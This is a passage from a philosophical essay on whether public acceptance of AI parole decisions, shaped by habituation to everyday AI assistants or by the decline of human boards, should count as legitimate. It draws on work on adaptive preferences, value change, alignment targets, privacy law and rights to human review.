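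The same reply applies to people who still reject AI parole decisions. Anyone who discounts acceptance because it comes from familiarity would also have to discount rejection that comes from unfamiliarity, and some people may reject these decisions because of a film they once saw or only because AI is new to them.

Colburn says the fault lies in covert influence, where a person is necessarily unaware of the true explanation for her preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour while admitting that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. An obvious way to test whether habituation is covert is to tell people about its influence on them. If the woman learns that she accepts AI parole decisions only because she is used to AI, and still accepts them, the influence on her wasn't covert in Colburn's sense.

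Even when an option really has disappeared, people can respond in very different ways. Breakey distinguishes five responses, shown in the table for a state that has replaced its parole board with an AI system.

| Type of change | What a resident might now think |
|---|---|
| Moral disapproval | I would still like a human board, but it's wrong to want one because people are prejudiced |
| Resignation | I would still like a human board, but what I want makes no difference |
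| Hellenistic adaptation | I have stopped wanting a human board because I was never going to get one |
| Sour grapes | Human boards were never any good (a belief formed without evidence) |
| Emotional habit | Whenever I think of human boards, I feel distaste and remember only their faults |

A pollster might record all five residents as accepting the system. Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, which means giving up desires one can't fulfil, as the Stoics and Epicureans advised. This makes people happier and involves no false belief. Yet he is cautious about giving even these preferences certain roles in politics, and the parole case shows why. A resident may be right to stop longing for a human board for the sake of peace of mind, but that isn't a reason for the state not to bring one back.

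Bringing the board back would also show who had changed least. In Breakey's account, people with the emotional habit never lost their original desire, and they readily admit to it once what they wanted becomes available.

### Judging how acceptance arose

Some kinds of cause might disqualify a preference, even if merely having a cause doesn't. Ammann (2023), in *The Value Change Problem*, argues that AI systems must neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. By that standard, it would also be wrong for a system to keep people hostile to AI triage after honest trials had shown it to be safe. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract with the same argument, treats values as malleable rather than fixed, so freezing them isn't a neutral choice.

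Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, not on whether the new value is good. She compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The third watches video after video because an algorithm keeps recommending them. All three acquire the same harmless taste, so any objection must concern how they acquired it.

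Ammann judges each case by how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By that standard, the attentive listener's change is legitimate, the cult member's is not, and the video watcher's is somewhere in between. She offers this standard as a starting point rather than a complete theory.

Habituation through an email assistant most resembles the video watcher's case. The woman chose to use the assistant, but she never set out to change her mind about parole. She may not have noticed the change, in which case she could hardly have redirected it.

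Other work offers more specific tests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Elster and Khader give reasons to check whether people had real alternatives, and Ammann's idea of redirecting a change leads to a test of whether the change can be reversed. According to Breakey, the philosopher Donald Bruckner counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. The table applies these tests to different ways the woman could have come to accept AI parole decisions.

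| Test | She learned how well AI decides | She merely got used to AI | The human board has declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would she accept AI if she knew the relevant facts? | Yes, if her evidence was about parole | Unclear, as she may have no false belief to correct | Yes, if AI is now better than what is left of the board |
| Is there a real alternative? | Yes, if a competent board still exists | Yes, if a competent board still exists | No |
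| Could she or the state reverse the change? | Yes, and bad results would give her a reason to | Yes, but little would prompt her to reconsider | Only slowly and at great cost |
| Would she endorse her acceptance on reflection? | Probably, and she could give her reasons | Unclear until she learns the cause | As a choice between what is left, but perhaps not the board's decline |

Better-informed judgement is the best standard for deciding whether acceptance should count, but only if the information is about the system making the serious decision. If a woman accepts AI parole decisions because AI planned her travel well, telling her how the parole system performs may change her mind.

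Mere familiarity is the hardest case, because it can change someone's opinion without a false belief or a missing alternative. When the woman learns why her opinion changed, she may say that she never had a reason and simply stopped noticing AI. But she may also say that she used to be nervous about AI for no good reason, like someone boarding a plane for the first time, and that using it made her less nervous. If her nervousness was unfounded, familiarity has corrected a mistake. Checking this requires comparing her earlier fears with the parole system's actual record, so even a test of how an opinion formed depends partly on how good the system is.

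Endorsement on reflection also has a well-known weakness, because a person's upbringing can shape the standards she reflects with. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but on reflection she disapproves of her disobedience, because she judges it by the standard she was brought up with. Someone who has used AI all her life may similarly have learned from it what a fair decision looks like. Her endorsement would then add little support to her original answer.

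When the human board has deteriorated, people can sincerely and sensibly accept AI while agreeing to less than the ministry thinks. The woman prefers AI to an understaffed board with a long backlog, which doesn't show that she would prefer it to a well-run one. Khader holds that when people choose reasonably in bad conditions, reformers should change the conditions rather than the preferences. Here, that would mean rebuilding the board and then asking again.

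All these tests have to apply to opponents as well as supporters. Suppose that 15 points of the 55 percent support come from informed judgement, 20 from familiarity and 20 from the loss of the human option. If half of the familiarity group would endorse their view on reflection, and the ministry excludes everyone who accepts AI only for lack of an alternative, support falls to 25 points. That is less than the 45 percent opposition, but the opposition has not been tested in the same way.

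But 30 of those 45 points may come from people who object only because AI is strange to them and would drop the objection on reflection. That would leave 15 points of opposition against 25 of support. If the ministry tested only the supporters, it would reach the opposite conclusion.

A ministry could reasonably use such a procedure to decide how much weight to give a survey, but not to discount election votes, which count regardless of what caused them. The procedure also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the questions. Kanwal and Tran note that people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A developer that stands to profit from the answer shouldn't prompt the reflection.

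### Replacing preferences with agreed norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the alignment target at all. In their view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of those things but have no authority in themselves. Even the raters who compare chatbot answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road.

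Under this approach, the convenience of AI in everyday tasks does not justify using it for serious decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a score learned from people's preferences can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people can usually say how they would trade cost against quality. They warn that such a score is unlikely to be a good guide in other contexts. Even widespread satisfaction with AI travel itineraries would not authorise a parole system to do anything. Its standards would have to come from a negotiation about parole, which might, for instance, require the system to give reasons or to consider how a prisoner has changed since being sentenced.

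Some people's opinions might also count more than others'. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that copies published stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. For judgements about harmful content, they suggest choosing raters from the groups most affected, or even giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. In a negotiation about parole, prisoners and victims of crime would then have more say than a voter who has merely become comfortable with AI.

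Kanwal and Tran keep preferences as part of the target but want developers to govern how AI systems help to form them. They limit what a system may do to a person's preferences and beliefs, and they treat the way designers present the system's actions as a separate issue. Defaults and the framing of options can change what people want even if nothing is wrong with the AI's answers, and designers and institutions are responsible for those choices. They would limit how quickly preferences change as well as how much they change in total. They would also require more of systems that persist, personalise themselves or have a lot of influence, which would probably include an assistant that someone uses every day.

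However, limits of this kind may be a poor defence against habituation, because it can have a political effect without changing anyone much. If a year with an email assistant makes each user slightly more accepting of AI parole decisions, the company is unlikely to exceed any sensible limit for one person. But the same small shift across tens of millions of users could turn minority support into majority support. Several companies could also contribute to the shift while each stays within its limit.

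Agreed norms have a related problem because habit can change them, just as it can change preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to adapt to norms and institutions "as they evolve", but routine AI use may be one cause of changes in norms.

American privacy law shows how routine use of a technology can have consequences that users did not agree to. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and since *Katz v. United States* (1967) that protection has depended largely on whether people can reasonably expect privacy. Vitiello (2018) argues that court decisions allowed technological innovation to determine how much privacy the amendment protects. People who use mobile phones have to share information with a company, and by sharing it they lost some of their protection against the police, although they had agreed only to a phone service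 and not to police surveillance.

*United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned police who had tracked a man's car by GPS for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that even people who dislike losing privacy to new technology may "reconcile themselves to this development as inevitable", in a passage quoted by *Reason*. In Breakey's terms, that could be either resignation or Hellenistic adaptation, and a court that looked only at what people expected couldn't tell which.

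Negotiation offers some protection against this kind of drift. Habit can change a norm without anyone proposing the change, whereas negotiators have to propose it, justify it and face the people who would lose by it. If parole norms could change only through a new negotiation, the spread of email assistants wouldn't automatically change them, though it might still influence the negotiators' views.

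Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow systems to follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. This offers weaker protection because somebody has to guess what people would agree to, and may well base that guess on what people already tolerate.

### Consent to decisions about other people

Maya risks only her own health by letting an agent adjust her medication, while a voter who approves of AI parole decisions mostly puts prisoners and victims of crime at risk. This is a reason to hold the voter's acceptance to a higher standard than Maya's. Amy's love of tennis deserves respect despite its origins, largely because it concerns her own life. If her parents had instead taught her to enjoy making other children practise, nobody would think her enjoyment was enough to justify doing so.

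Prisoners don't consent to human parole boards either, and voters make decisions about other people whenever they choose a government. Holding AI to a stricter test than human boards could also do harm. If an AI system made fewer mistakes than a human board, then each year it failed the test, some people would stay in prison whom it would have released. A fair test would therefore have to apply to the human board as well.

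Requiring justification instead of consent avoids part of this difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers justify an AI system's standards to each person with a stake in them, on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject. Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner whose risk score ruled out a parole hearing, could reasonably reject a rule under which nobody had to listen to him. He would have much less reason to reject a system that could grant release by itself but had to send every refusal to a human board.

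A victim of crime might reject that second system if it released dangerous people, and the state would owe her an answer too. That answer would depend on how many people reoffend and on what a fair hearing requires, not on whether the public had got used to AI.

### Limits that don't depend on opinion

A legislature could also guarantee some protections regardless of shifts in public opinion, such as a right to have a human review any serious decision that AI makes about a person. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already includes a version of this right, with exceptions.

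American courts have had to consider similar limits on surveillance. *Reasonable Expectation of Privacy*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that if privacy protection depended only on what people actually expect, a government could remove it by announcing or practising surveillance until nobody expected privacy. Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose opinion in *Katz* had introduced the test of expectations, came to appreciate this danger and wrote in 1971 that the courts must "transcend the search for subjective expectations".

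In 1979, the Supreme Court suggested a way to do this. *Do Subjective Expectations of Privacy Matter in Fourth Amendment Law?*, a legal blog post, describes the passage, which concerns people who expect no privacy where expecting it would have been reasonable. For them, judges would replace the usual test with a purely "normative inquiry" into what the law ought to protect. The majority in *Jones* instead set a minimum, holding that the Fourth Amendment must protect people at least as much as it did when it was adopted. It criticised Alito for relying on expectations "even when that eliminates rights that previously existed".

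A right to human review could be a similar minimum for AI decisions. It would also help preserve the human option, because a state that has to provide reviews must keep training people to conduct them. The public could then compare AI with competent human decision-makers and still choose either.

One objection to a permanent limit is that it gives an earlier public the special authority that defenders of present preferences reject. Another is that human review might not improve the decisions. Suppose an AI system gets 10 of every 100 parole decisions wrong. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, health professionals accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations. Reviewers who did the same would correct 5 of the 10 mistakes, but if they also overturned more than 5 of the 90 correct decisions, review would increase the number of mistakes.

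Supporters of the right would then have to defend it on other grounds. They could argue, for example, that a prisoner is entitled to an explanation from a person who is accountable for the decision. That defence is weak if the reviewer only approves whatever is on the screen, so the right would need to guarantee the reviewer enough time and authority to disagree.

A limit can also be hard to change without being permanent. A legislature could require two votes, several years apart, to abolish human review, and keep the reviews going in between. Enthusiasm from a burst of good publicity would have time to fade, and the reviews would produce evidence about whether people or AI made better decisions. The delay wouldn't remove the effects of habituation, which might grow, but legislators would vote while a working human alternative still existed.
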